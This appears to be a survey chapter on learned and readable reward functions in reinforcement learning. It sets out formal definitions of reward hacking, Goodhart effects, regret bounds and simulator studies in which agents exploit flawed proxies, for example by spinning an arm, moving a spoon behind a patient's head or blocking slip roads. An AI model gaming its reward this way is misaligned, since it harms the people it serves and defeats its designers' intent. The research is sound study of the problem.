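Experts also find it difficult to judge a reward function by reading it. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to choose between reward functions for a small test task. When the practitioners saw the alignment coefficient as well as the reward functions, their rate of choosing a reward that trained a good agent rose by 41%, and they reported less mental effort. In the Lunar Lander study by Muslimani and colleagues, practitioners could read a description and pseudocode for each of the eight features, but without the coefficient their rewards rarely worked. Those who had the coefficient also reported a 30% lower workload.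 Both studies were small, but they suggest that experts should check a readable reward against examples of behaviour as well as read it.

Non-experts may need several kinds of information at once. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* reports an experiment in which 124 participants tried to understand an agent in a simple strategy game. Each participant saw saliency maps, bars showing which types of reward the agent expected, both, or neither. Only the group that saw both understood the agent significantly better than the group that saw neither.

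Work from 2026 tests whether explanations help people correct a reward. Merker and colleagues designed their user study to test, among other things, whether explanations make a robot's questions easier to answer and their purpose easier to understand. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants teach a real robot arm to carry a mug upright and close to the table, away from a laptop and other people. They give demonstrations with no guidance, after watching the robot act on its current reward, or after receiving an explanation of what that reward is missing. The researchers then compare the rewards learned under each condition. The same design, with a reward tree as the explanation, could show whether reading a reward helps people more than watching the agent.

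## Why a nearly correct reward can produce bad behaviour

An agent trained on a reward tree can behave badly even when every rule in the tree looks sensible to a person reading it. Training pushes the agent towards whatever the reward overrates, even if it was rare in the data used to learn the reward.

### Three situations

Suppose a task has only three situations, A, B and C, and the agent can stay in any of them. The reference policy is a known, acceptable way of acting, such as the behaviour of the agents whose trajectories people compared.

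| Situation | Share of the reference policy's time | True reward per step | Proxy reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| C | 49% | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1% | −1 | 2 |

The proxy is wrong only in B, where it is 3 points too high. Under the reference policy, the error averages 0.03 points per step, and the correlation between the proxy and true rewards is about 0.83. But the best policy for the proxy stays in B forever and earns a true reward of −1 per step. The reference policy earns 0.49, and an agent that stayed in A would earn 1.

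The averages look good because they weight each error by how often the reference policy encounters it. Training an agent on the proxy changes those weights, and B's share of the time rises from 1% to 100%.

Even a small error in the rare situation can produce bad behaviour. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers from a language model, where the worst answer has a probability of 2%. The proxy scores the worst answer 0.64 and the best 0.62. With that 0.02 lead, strong optimisation picks the worst answer every time.

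### How a leaf creates such a situation

A reward tree can easily reward bad behaviour, because each leaf gives the same reward to everything inside its boundaries. Suppose one leaf covers all moments when a robot is within five metres of its charging dock. Of the 1,000 recorded steps in the leaf, 990 come from gentle approaches and have a value of 1 each. The other 10 come from fast approaches that hit the dock and have a value of −1 each. The leaf's reward is the average of these values, 0.98, and a robot that rams the dock receives it too.

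Ramming the dock even earns more reward than approaching gently. If an attempt lasts 200 steps, a gentle robot that takes 100 steps to reach the leaf collects 98 points. A fast robot that gets there in 40 steps collects 157, provided the attempt continues after the collision.

A test on speed would fix this, but fast approaches are so rare that they may decide only two or three labels in 1,000. If pruning weighs the usual penalty per leaf against the fraction of errors, it will remove a test that affects so few labels. Pruning to keep the tree readable can therefore remove the tests that deal with rare situations. In Bewley and Lecue's first Lunar Lander run with a human, the tree similarly rewarded being near the ground at any speed.

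A rare situation can also get its own leaf with an inflated reward, like the leaf in the Chase tree that was based on a single step of a good flight.

### When a proxy cannot be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. Write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the average returns of a policy π under two reward functions. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ in the set under consideration such that

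J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy return while lowering the true return. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable.

Their example is a robot that cleans some or all of three rooms: an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Cleaning each room is truly worth 1 point. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but leaves out the kitchen is unhackable, because it never ranks one set of rooms above another that is truly worth more. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which is truly worth twice as much.

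If the robot can also choose at random whether to clean a room, instead of always or never cleaning it, even the first proxy becomes hackable. Switching from always cleaning the kitchen to cleaning the attic half the time raises the proxy reward from 0 to 0.5 but lowers the true reward from 1 to 0.5.

Skalse and colleagues proved that if the set contains all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. The argument is easiest for policies that can toss a coin at the start of an attempt. If two rewards never disagree, some policy is best under both and some policy is worst under both. A weighted coin that chooses between these two can produce any return in between. If another policy earns as much as a coin with a 40% chance of choosing the best policy under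 the true reward, but as much as a 60% coin under the proxy, then a 50% coin has a higher true return than this policy and a lower proxy return, so the rewards are hackable. To rule this out, every policy must match the same coin under both rewards, which makes the rankings identical.

Considering only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy, or only nearly deterministic ones, doesn't help, because these sets still leave room for small adjustments in every direction. A finite set of policies, however, always has an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward by treating some policies as equal when the true reward ranks one above the other.

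By this standard, nearly every reward tree is hackable, even one that never ranks a worse situation above a better one. Suppose three places have true rewards of 10, 4 and 0, and a tree puts the first two in one leaf with a reward of 7 and gives the last one 0. A policy that stays in the middle place earns a true reward of 4 and gets 7 from the tree. A policy that splits its time equally between the best and worst places earns a true average of 5 but gets only 3.5 from the tree, so the tree gives the better policy the lower reward. Skalse and colleagues make the same point with a smooth hill as the true reward and a flat step as the proxy.

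The paper acknowledges that its definition is very strict. It treats a reversal that barely lowers the true return the same as a disastrous one. It also counts policies with a high true return and a low proxy return, which an agent trained on the proxy is unlikely to find, so a hackable reward may never be hacked in practice. The paper still concludes that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable, and recommends using them to train a policy in a controlled setting, then checking the policy itself before anyone relies on it.

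### Worse than the reference policy

A more practical definition has to separate reasonable proxies from hopeless ones, and mediocre results from bad ones. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use the reference policy for both purposes. A proxy counts as reasonable if it correlates with the true reward over the situations and actions that the reference policy visits:

r = average of [(proxy − mean proxy) / σ(proxy)] × [(true − mean true) / σ(true)], with r > 0

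The averages and standard deviations σ are computed over the reference policy's occupancy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns a lower true return than the reference policy. The example with A, B and C is a case of reward hacking, since r is 0.83 and the true reward falls from 0.49 to −1. Training an agent on the exact opposite of the true reward is not reward hacking, because that reward is not a proxy for the true one.

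In their traffic example, a few self-driving cars share a motorway with human drivers, and the true goal is to shorten everyone's journey. Average speed is a reasonable proxy because higher speeds go with shorter journeys in ordinary traffic. But the self-driving cars can raise the average by blocking the slip roads, which keeps the motorway flowing freely while the cars on the slip roads wait indefinitely. Human drivers almost never do this, so it hardly affects the correlation between speed and journey time.

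If the reference policy never visits a situation, the correlation puts no limit on the proxy's error there. Suppose the policy splits its time equally between A and C. The average error is then zero and the correlation is exactly 1, but the best policy for the proxy still stays in B. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) encounters the same problem in its search for the worst true reward that fits a given correlation. That reward can be arbitrarily low in unvisited situations.

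*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that this definition is less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. Its weakness is that it depends on the choice of reference policy. An agent that does real harm may not count as hacking if the reference policy is terrible, and a useful agent can count as hacking if the reference policy is excellent.

Neither definition measures how bad the outcome is. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) compares the agent with what would happen if nobody deployed it. A robot that knocks over a vase falls below this baseline, but that is not a catastrophe. The paper therefore adds a lower reference point, the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want, and measures how far the agent has fallen from the baseline towards it. In the example, spending equal time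 in each situation might serve as such a course of events, and it earns 0. The agent that stays in B does even worse, about as badly as a malicious agent would, because B happens to be the worst situation.

### Goodhart's law as geometry

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In reinforcement learning, it describes a typical pattern during training, in which the true return first rises with the proxy and then falls. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain this pattern with geometry.

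A policy's return is the sum of its occupancy times the reward over all situations and actions. If each policy is a point whose coordinates are its occupancies, then each reward function is a direction, and the return measures how far the point lies in that direction. The points for all possible policies form a solid with flat faces and corners. The corners are policies without randomness, and for any reward, at least one corner is optimal.

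Take a lander that can spend its time on the pad, on a nearby ledge or on some rocks, in any proportion:

| Place | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pad | 9 | 4 |
| Ledge | 0 | 5 |
| Rocks | −9 | 0 |

A random policy spends a third of its time in each place and earns a true reward of 0. The fastest way to raise the proxy is to move time from the rocks to the other two places, with twice as much going to the ledge as to the pad. This also raises the true reward, because both rewards are lowest on the rocks. Once the lander spends no time on the rocks, it spends 44% of its time on the pad and 56% on the ledge, and earns a true reward of 4. The only way to raise the proxy further is to move time from the pad to the ledge, which brings the true reward back down to 0.

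Geometrically, the policy moves in the direction of the proxy reward until it hits a face of the solid, then slides along that face towards a corner. Before it reaches the face, the true return rises as long as the angle between the proxy and true rewards is below 90° (here it is 41°). Each time the policy hits another face, it changes direction, and moving in the new direction may reduce the true return. A smaller angle between the rewards makes such a reduction less likely. The angle is zero only if the two rewards rank all policies identically.

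In the example with A, B and C, the angle is 120° even though the correlation is 0.83. The angle weights every situation equally, while the correlation weights each situation by how often the reference policy visits it. A designer who has checked a reward only on recorded behaviour doesn't know the angle.

Karwowski and colleagues tested how often the true return rises and then falls in small grids, random environments and branching trees of decisions. They found this pattern in 19.3% of 30,400 data points. Their proxies were mixtures of the true reward and another random reward, so this figure is weak evidence of how often a reward learned from people would fail. It does show that a wrong reward often causes no such fall.

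They also proved when it is safe to continue training, given an upper limit θ on the angle. Training should stop once the gain in proxy return per unit of movement falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy's direction. For the lander, this threshold is 2.45. The gain drops from 3.74 to 0.71 once the lander has no more time to shift away from the rocks, so training stops exactly at the peak. The rule prevented every fall in their experiments, but it guards against all true rewards within the angle, and the return under most of them would have kept rising. As a result, it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

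Whether further optimisation helps also depends on how the errors are distributed. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises results for cases where the proxy equals the true value plus an error. Optimisation remains useful if very large errors are rarer than very large true values, because the options with the highest proxy scores are then mostly good. If such errors are more common, the top scores come mostly from errors, and selecting the highest-scoring options becomes useless or harmful.

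For a flawed reward to produce bad behaviour, the agent must also be able to find the overrated situation and stay there. According to *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. If the agent's abilities are limited enough, maximising a proxy with a modest amount of information can still improve on the present state. This fits the simulated tasks, where a beginner and an expert can behave very differently on the same reward.

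### Training error and regret

Researchers usually judge a learned reward by its error on recorded data, but users care about regret, which is how much less true reward the trained policy earns than the best possible policy. In the example with A, B and C, the best policy stays in A and earns 1 per step, while the trained policy stays in B and earns −1. The regret is therefore 2 per step, the largest possible in this task.

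Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) proved in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a low training error does not guarantee low regret. If the data cover every situation, a low enough error does guarantee it, but the threshold depends on the rarest situations. The same three situations show why. The true gap between A and B is 2, so the proxy's errors must total at least 2 before B can look as good as A. The way to do this with the smallest average error is to overrate B by 2, which adds 0.01 × 2 = 0.02, because B makes up 1% of the data. An average error below 0.02 therefore rules out the failure. If B made up only 0.01% of the data, the error would have to be below 0.0002, and if B never appeared, no error would be low enough.

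A task like flying a jet has a state of 37 numbers, and most combinations of them will never appear in 200 recorded flights, so it is hard to see how anyone could reduce the error enough to use this guarantee.

The other factor is coverage, which measures how well the data represent the agent's final policy. The agent spends 100% of its time in B, but only 1% of the data come from there, a ratio of 100. The proxy's error on this policy is therefore at most 100 times its average error, or 3, and here it is exactly 3. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses coverage to turn the error of a learned reward into an upper bound on regret. It first subtracts the average over actions in each context, since only the differences between actions affect the choice. The bound is uninformative when the agent chooses something that never appears in the data, and it applies to single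 decisions, not to long sequences.

More preference labels do not necessarily produce a better policy. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) studied linear rewards learned from such labels with the Bradley-Terry model. As the number of labels grows, the estimated reward converges to the true one when error is measured on the kinds of pairs that people compared. But they constructed cases in which the policy that picks the action with the highest estimated reward earns at least 0.1 less reward on average than the best policy, however many labels there are.

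A nearly correct reward can produce bad behaviour because some options may hardly appear in the labels. Suppose a bad option appears in only one comparison, against an option better by 1 point. With a temperature of 1, the bad option wins that comparison 27% of the time. When it wins, the learned reward overrates it and the agent picks it, even if the other options have a million labels between them. Zhu and colleagues avoid this by marking down options that the data represent poorly. Online reward learning can also correct the error, but only while people are still labelling.

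### Harmful, harmless and helpful errors

All these results concern the policy that training would eventually reach. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, April 2026) instead examines how the policy changes during training. It studies policy gradient methods, which directly raise the probability of choices with above-average reward. Language models are usually trained this way, and each choice in the paper's analysis is a complete answer to a prompt.

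| Error in the proxy reward | Effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A bad option gets a higher reward than the best one | Harmful | Training may end at the bad option |
| A bad option that is common at the start gets a middling reward | Harmful | The policy gets stuck on it for a long time |
| An option gets a wrong reward that is below the starting average | Usually harmless | The option does not gain probability |
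| An option that is very rare at the start gets a wrong reward | Harmless if training is short enough | The option hardly affects the updates |
| A middling option that is common at the start gets a low reward | Helpful | The policy goes straight to the best option |

In the simplest version of their setting, each option has a score that determines its probability, and training raises the score at the rate

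probability of the option × (its reward − the current average reward)

Suppose a policy initially picks the best option, which has a reward of 1, with a probability of 1%, and a middling option, which has a reward of 0.8, with a probability of 30%. Every other option has a reward of −1, so the average reward is −0.44. The middling option's score rises at a rate of 0.37, about 26 times faster than the best option's rate of 0.014. The policy therefore settles on the middling option first, and Shang and colleagues proved that it can stay there arbitrarily long if the best option's initial probability is low enough. If the proxy wrongly gives the middling option a reward of −1, that option's score falls and the best option takes over much sooner.

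Under this rule, the error in B does little harm early in training, since B has a probability of only 1% under the reference policy. If we treat A, B and C as three options, A's score at first rises about 16 times as fast as B's. The policy concentrates on A, and the true reward climbs from 0.49 to almost 1. But B keeps a small probability and has a higher proxy reward than A, so with enough training the policy moves to B and the true reward falls to −1. The guarantee for rare options covers only a limited training time, and the maximum starting probability it allows shrinks exponentially as that time grows.

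The path also depends on the training method. Following the steepest route in the geometric account would shift time from C to B starting with the first step, so the true reward would fall immediately. An error may therefore be harmful with one algorithm but not another, even though both maximise the same reward.

The proofs by Shang and colleagues cover a much simpler setting than landing a craft or flying a jet: one decision with a fixed list of options and no later states, a simple policy, and exact knowledge of how each change to the policy affects the average reward. In a control task, each action changes which situations come next, so a slight change in each of 200 actions can lead to a situation that the starting policy almost never reached. This makes it unclear what counts as a rare option. The planning agent that flew the jets compared predicted flights directly instead of using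 policy gradient, so it could favour an overrated situation as soon as a sampled plan reached it.

Some of the pattern probably carries over. The RoboCar agent collected moderate rewards for facing away from its goal and needed hundreds of attempts before it visited the goal more often, which looks much like getting stuck on a middling option. But even for language models, the classification predicts only part of what happens. Shang and colleagues used it to build better accuracy scores for reward models, and the correlation between these scores and the trained model's improvement stayed below 0.4.

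### What a readable reward adds

These definitions and theorems depend only on the reward's outputs, not on whether a person can read it. A tree and a neural network with the same outputs would therefore be equally hackable, with the same correlation, angle and regret. A short tree may even be at a disadvantage, because it has to give the same reward to situations that a network could score differently.

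A person can see from a tree where it extrapolates. A leaf reached through four tests restricts at most four features. In the jet experiments, which had 30 features, such a leaf would cover every possible value of at least 26 of them, including values far from any in the recorded flights. A program can list the lowest and highest recorded value of each feature in the leaf. Comparing these ranges with the leaf's boundaries would show a designer, for instance, that a leaf for being close to the dock contains almost no fast approaches.

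The form of the reward also affects how far it can go wrong outside the data. A threshold tree can never give an unfamiliar situation more than the reward of its highest leaf. A linear reward has no such limit, so a weight of 2 on speed, learned from trajectories with speeds up to 1, gives 20 points for a speed of 10. Readers can see both facts in the reward function itself, while a network's output far from its data is hard to predict without testing it.

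Liu, Sun and Zheng use readability in another way. One version of their method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. It then finds the weights that fit the known correlation but under which a given policy would do worst. This gives a short list of the features on which the policy is most exposed, which a person can check first.

Finding a gap in the data is not enough to predict bad behaviour. Most of the space that a leaf covers is harmless or physically impossible, and the tree does not show which parts an agent can reach. In the three-situation example, a reader could see that the reward for B is based on 1% of the data, but would still need to know that B is bad and that the agent can stay there.

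## Measured failures in simulated tasks

In a simulator, researchers can check whether agents seek out situations that a learned reward scores too highly. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) reported the first systematic tests of this with rewards learned from preference labels.

### Accurate rewards, bad agents

Tien and colleagues focused on three tasks. In Reacher, an arm with two joints must move its fingertip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm. For each task they trained an expert on the true reward, replaced between 0% and 100% of its actions with random ones, and recorded 324 trajectories. An oracle labelled every possible pair, which gave 52,326 error-free labels. They trained a neural network to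 learn a reward from these labels, then trained a new agent on that reward for a million steps.

| Task | Held-out labels predicted correctly | Success rate, agent trained on the learned reward | Success rate, agent trained on the true reward | Learned return of the first agent | Learned return of the second agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% | 45.0 | 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% | 277 | 124 |
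| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% | 16.6 | 10.3 |

The last two columns show that the agents that failed scored higher than the experts on the learned reward, so the training algorithm was not at fault. The result was similar in Lunar Lander. The learned reward predicted 94.3% of held-out labels, but agents trained on it had an average true return of −747, compared with 179 for agents trained on the true reward.

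The Reacher agent folded its arm and spun at speeds far above any in the recordings. Fast rotation and high reward were slightly correlated in the recordings, so the network gave a small bonus for speed. In Feeding, nearly every recorded spoon approached the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward the signed difference between the spoon and mouth positions instead of the distance between them. A spoon 10 cm in front of the mouth scores −10 on both measures, but a spoon 10 cm behind it scores +10 on the signed difference. The robot therefore moved the spoon towards the patient's head and even behind it.

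HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, was an exception. With 7,140 or more labels, the learned reward gave the expert a score about equal to or higher than that of the agent trained on it. The true reward in HalfCheetah depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the network received as an input.

### Irrelevant inputs, wrong labels and missing information

Eight of the 13 input features in Reacher have no effect on the true reward. Removing them greatly improved the agents' performance, which fell almost linearly with the number left in. In Feeding, however, removing irrelevant inputs did not help, because the misleading pattern involved the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the reward needs.

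A small amount of label noise can do a lot of harm. In the runs where Tien and colleagues counted the errors, a simulated person who followed the Bradley-Terry model mislabelled just under 3% of pairs. The reward learned from these labels predicted held-out labels at least as well as one learned from perfect labels, but it produced much worse agents. The rewards for the simulated jets tolerated about 20% wrong labels, so sensitivity to noise depends on the set-up.

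With the state of the food hidden from the reward network in Feeding, the robot learned to bring the spoon to the mouth while spilling the food. It succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 97% when the network had full information. (The 97% is well above the 60% in the table, so the settings must have differed.) An agent trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without access to the state of the food, so the learned reward needed this information even though the policy did not.

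Some goals also depend on several inputs at once. A proper scratch needs contact with the right spot, enough movement since the last contact and limited force. The network received all the necessary inputs but never learned to combine them, even when the researchers made it larger and gave it more data. Agents improved sharply once the researchers added one input indicating whether a scratch had just happened.

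### Driven off the data

Tien and colleagues measured how far training moved the agents from the recorded behaviour. They trained a classifier to distinguish moments in the recordings from moments in the agent's behaviour, and used it to estimate the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. In Feeding, the divergence was 4.7 when the reward network's inputs included information about the food and 45.7 when they did not. The divergence does not track failure perfectly, since removing irrelevant inputs in Feeding raised it from 4.7 to 7.0.

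The learned rewards were also compared with the true one using EPIC, a measure of the distance between reward functions. On recorded behaviour, the reward learned from noisy labels was closer to the true reward than the one learned from perfect labels (0.136 against 0.165). On the behaviour that agents produced during training, the reward learned from perfect labels was closer (0.130 against 0.164). Someone testing only on recorded behaviour would therefore have picked the reward that was less accurate during training.

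Two remedies failed in preliminary tests. Subtracting a penalty for straying from the training data made performance worse, apparently because the agent learned to exploit the fixed classifier that computed the penalty. Collecting labels on ten new trajectories after each of 50 rounds of training did not solve the problem either. In Bewley and Lecue's online runs, by contrast, a person's later labels seem to have corrected the reward.

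### When chance decides which goal the reward captures

In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built six small grid tasks in which the recordings contain a misleading cue. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves and calms when it stops. In good recordings the agent walks straight to its goal and stops there, so calm water predicts success. An agent trained on a reward for calm water can collect it by standing still anywhere. They limited recordings with low returns to at most 10% of the total, to imitate real data in which people avoid serious failures.

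With 300 labels, the standard method had an average return of 8.7 in a task with lava, with a standard deviation of 12.8 over five runs. The returns varied mostly because the learned reward favored the wrong goal in some runs. In a separate series of 25 runs, the standard method failed six times. When the labels fit the right and wrong goals almost equally well, a network can learn either one by chance.

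Chen and colleagues reduced the failures to two in 25 by sorting some trajectories into a single ranking. Each new position in the ranking implies many labels that people would otherwise have to give. The difference could still be due to chance (p = 0.08). The standard method became equally steady only with 1,500 labels, five times the budget, and some runs still failed with 900. More labels presumably helped here because a few recordings showed the agent stopping in the wrong place, whereas almost no recording in Feeding showed a spoon behind the patient's head.

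### Readable formulas that failed

All these learned rewards were neural networks, so their failures alone can't show whether opacity was the cause. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested nine readable, hand-written proxy rewards. They trained agents of different sizes on each proxy, with the largest policy networks between a hundred and ten thousand times the size of the smallest.

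| Simulator | What is wrong with the proxy | Did larger agents lose true reward? | Abruptly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses average speed instead of journey time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic policy | Penalises health costs too little | No | No |
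| Pandemic policy | Leaves out political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid (video game) | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
| Riverraid (video game) | Penalises shooting | No | No |
| Insulin dosing | Uses health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

The average-speed proxy led larger networks to block slip roads. Smaller networks let the car merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly, so a trial with only a small network would have missed the failure. Suppose 20 cars are on the motorway and one is waiting to join. If it merges and everyone drives at 18 metres per second, the average speed is 18. If it stays put and the others drive at 20, the average is 400/21, or about 19, so the proxy gives a higher reward for keeping the car off the motorway. The formula is easy to read, but a reader has to do this calculation to see the problem.

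In Riverraid, longer training on the smoothness proxy eventually lowered the true reward, but larger networks did not. In the traffic simulation, giving the agent finer control over acceleration lowered the true reward while the proxy reward stayed about the same. The proxy and true rewards were positively correlated in most cases, so checking their correlation would have given little warning of these failures.

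Two of the failures are debatable. In the pandemic simulator, larger agents tightened restrictions early, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a loss because early restrictions may be unpopular. In the insulin task, larger agents reduced the patient's risk but used more insulin, which counted as a failure because the true reward was based on the expected cost to a patient with little money. Many patients would prefer these agents, which Pan and colleagues call misaligned. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* uses the same simulator but makes cost the proxy and health risk the true reward.

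### Rising success can hide a failure

Newer experiments show that a reward can pass sensible checks and still make a particular failure more common. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested rewards that score a robot from camera images and a written instruction. In one task, the robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Training on Robometer, one such reward model, raised the success rate, initially 17.2%, by 10.2 percentage points. It also raised the rate of opening the upper drawer instead, initially 14.1%, by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's true signal raised success by 13.9 points and left wrong-drawer failures almost unchanged. On a real robot arm, policies trained on Robometer in simulation opened the wrong drawer in 24% of trials, compared with 8% before that training.

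Robometer looked accurate because most failed attempts achieve very little and are easy to recognise. It scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but above a wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time. The average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 for all attempts together. Training tends to make above-average outcomes more common, as in the policy gradient analysis by Shang and colleagues, so successes and wrong-drawer failures both increased, while attempts that achieved very little decreased.

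Luo and colleagues used this account to predict whether a failure would become more common with training. They compared the failure's average score before training with that of the attempts it could replace. Their predictions were correct in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of them before training. In a block-stacking task, stacks with the wrong block rose from 20% to 69% in the one arrangement where they had predicted an increase, and disappeared in the other two.

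### Small differences in accuracy

Most preference learning uses only the direction of each preference. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) also uses its strength. In the control experiments, an oracle reports how much better one clip is than the other. The method ranks 16 comparisons at a time by strength and trains the reward network to give stronger preferences larger gaps in predicted reward. The table compares it with the standard Bradley-Terry method after 4,000 training labels. Returns are averages over five runs, with 95% confidence intervals.

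| Task | Label accuracy, standard | Label accuracy, ResponseRank | Final true return, standard | Final true return, ResponseRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 94.8% | 97.9% | 21 ± 33 | 168 ± 202 |
| HalfCheetah | 99.5% | 99.8% | 5,084 ± 862 | 5,345 ± 433 |
| Walker2d | 99.6% | 100.0% | 2,532 ± 792 | 2,364 ± 1,643 |
| Merging traffic | 84.5% | 84.3% | 11.6 ± 0.5 | 12.1 ± 0.3 |

In Swimmer, a three-point difference in accuracy accompanied an eightfold difference in return, but the intervals are so wide that a few lucky runs could explain the difference in return. In both Walker2d and merging traffic, the agents with the higher average return had the slightly less accurate reward function.

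A large drop in label accuracy can also have little effect on an agent's return. When Kaufmann and colleagues added heavy noise to the rewards used to generate the labels in HalfCheetah, the standard method's accuracy fell from 99.5% to 85.7%, but its agents lost only 12% of their return. Some of the drop in accuracy probably comes from errors in the labels used to measure it. Even so, label accuracy is a poor guide to how well an agent will do, probably because it ignores the size of the reward differences that the agent responds to.

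### Is a small tree harder to exploit than a network?

The argument for trees is that a small model can fit fewer coincidences in the data. Bewley and colleagues cite results from Tien and colleagues to support this, but those results are mixed. A larger reward network was closer to the true reward than a smaller one on the recorded data (an EPIC distance of 0.210 against 0.233), but further from it on the agents' own behaviour (0.707 against 0.598). Larger networks also did worse with few labels, but in the Feeding task with the full set of labels, performance rose steadily with network size.

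All of these models were networks, and even the smallest had about 10,000 weights in Reacher. A tree with 20 leaves has about 60 adjustable values, counting the feature and threshold of each test and the reward of each leaf. Because the difference in size is so large, the results for these networks may not apply to such a tree.

Limited capacity could also make things worse. The misleading patterns that Tien and colleagues found were simple. A single test on rotation speed would capture the one in Reacher, whereas recognising a proper scratch takes several tests together. A small tree may therefore keep the misleading pattern and prune the real rule, unless someone supplies a feature such as "scratched". The faulty RoboCar tree was also small. The formulas that Pan and colleagues tested were simpler than most trees, and their errors came from what the designer had measured or left out, which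 limiting capacity would not correct.

A better argument for trees is that their rewards are bounded. The Reacher agent could keep raising its learned reward by spinning faster, but with a threshold tree it would gain nothing from extra speed beyond the highest threshold. This limits how far the reward can lead the agent away from the data, though the agent might still receive more reward for a moderate spin than for reaching the target.

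The direct evidence does not favour trees over networks. In Kalra and Brown's CartPole and Beam Rider tests, agents trained on tree rewards and network rewards failed in similar ways. In the jet tasks, agents trained on network rewards flew better. In Bewley and Lecue's first runs with a human participant, the true return fell as training continued on a fixed tree, which showed that trees can be over-optimised, but those runs did not include a network for comparison.

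The robustness results for trees concern changes in the data. Bewley and Lecue found that their method was less sensitive to small changes in the data than the other tree-building methods they tried. When Bewley and colleagues compared trees with networks on the jets, they varied the quantity and quality of the data, but not how hard the agent optimised the reward.

No published experiment appears to compare a reward tree and a reward network, learned from the same labels, as optimisation increases. The jet simulator would suit such an experiment because the planner's effort can be adjusted. Bewley and colleagues varied this effort only when planning with the true reward. Repeating their test with a learned tree and a learned network would show whether the true return peaks and then falls, and which model's return falls first.

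## Ways to limit the damage

Labelling throughout training and stopping early both limit how far an agent can exploit a wrong reward. Other remedies change the reward or penalise the agent for unfamiliar behaviour. Researchers have tested several of these remedies on the same simulators of traffic, pandemic policy and insulin dosing, and on a small grid where a robot waters tomatoes.

### Repairing the reward

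Preference-Based Reward Repair starts from a reward that a person has written and learns a correction to it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, first released in October 2025 and since revised, presents the method. It works in rounds:

1. Train an agent on the hand-written reward plus the current correction, which starts at zero.
2. Record trajectories from this agent and from a reference policy.
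3. Collect preference labels for pairs with one trajectory from each.
4. Fit a new correction to all the labels so far.

These comparisons show what the agent is exploiting. In the example with A, B and C, the first agent stays in B, the worst situation. A person would prefer almost any trajectory from the reference policy, which earns an average proxy reward of 0.52 per step. If the correction lowers B's reward from 2 to below 0.52, A becomes the best place to be, and the next agent stays there.

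The labels alone don't determine whether to lower the reward for B or raise it elsewhere, so the loss has three parts:

loss = preference loss + λ₁ × (average of g(τ₁)² + g(τ₂)² over pairs that the hand-written reward ranks correctly) + λ₂ × (average of g(preferred trajectory)² over pairs that it ranks wrongly)

Here g(τ) is the total correction along trajectory τ. The first part is the usual Bradley-Terry loss for the corrected reward. The second discourages changes where the hand-written reward already agrees with the label. The third discourages raising the reward of the preferred trajectory when the hand-written reward and the label disagree.

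Suppose the hand-written reward gives a crash 12 points and a landing 10. Adding 4 points to the landing or taking 4 from the crash puts the landing ahead by 2, with a preference loss of 0.13 either way. But raising the landing's score adds 16λ₂ to the loss, while lowering the crash's score adds nothing, so training lowers the crash's score. This works well when the hand-written reward is too high somewhere, which is the usual cause of reward hacking. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink as correctly ranked pairs accumulate, so the labels can eventually override the assumption that the reward is too high rather than too low.

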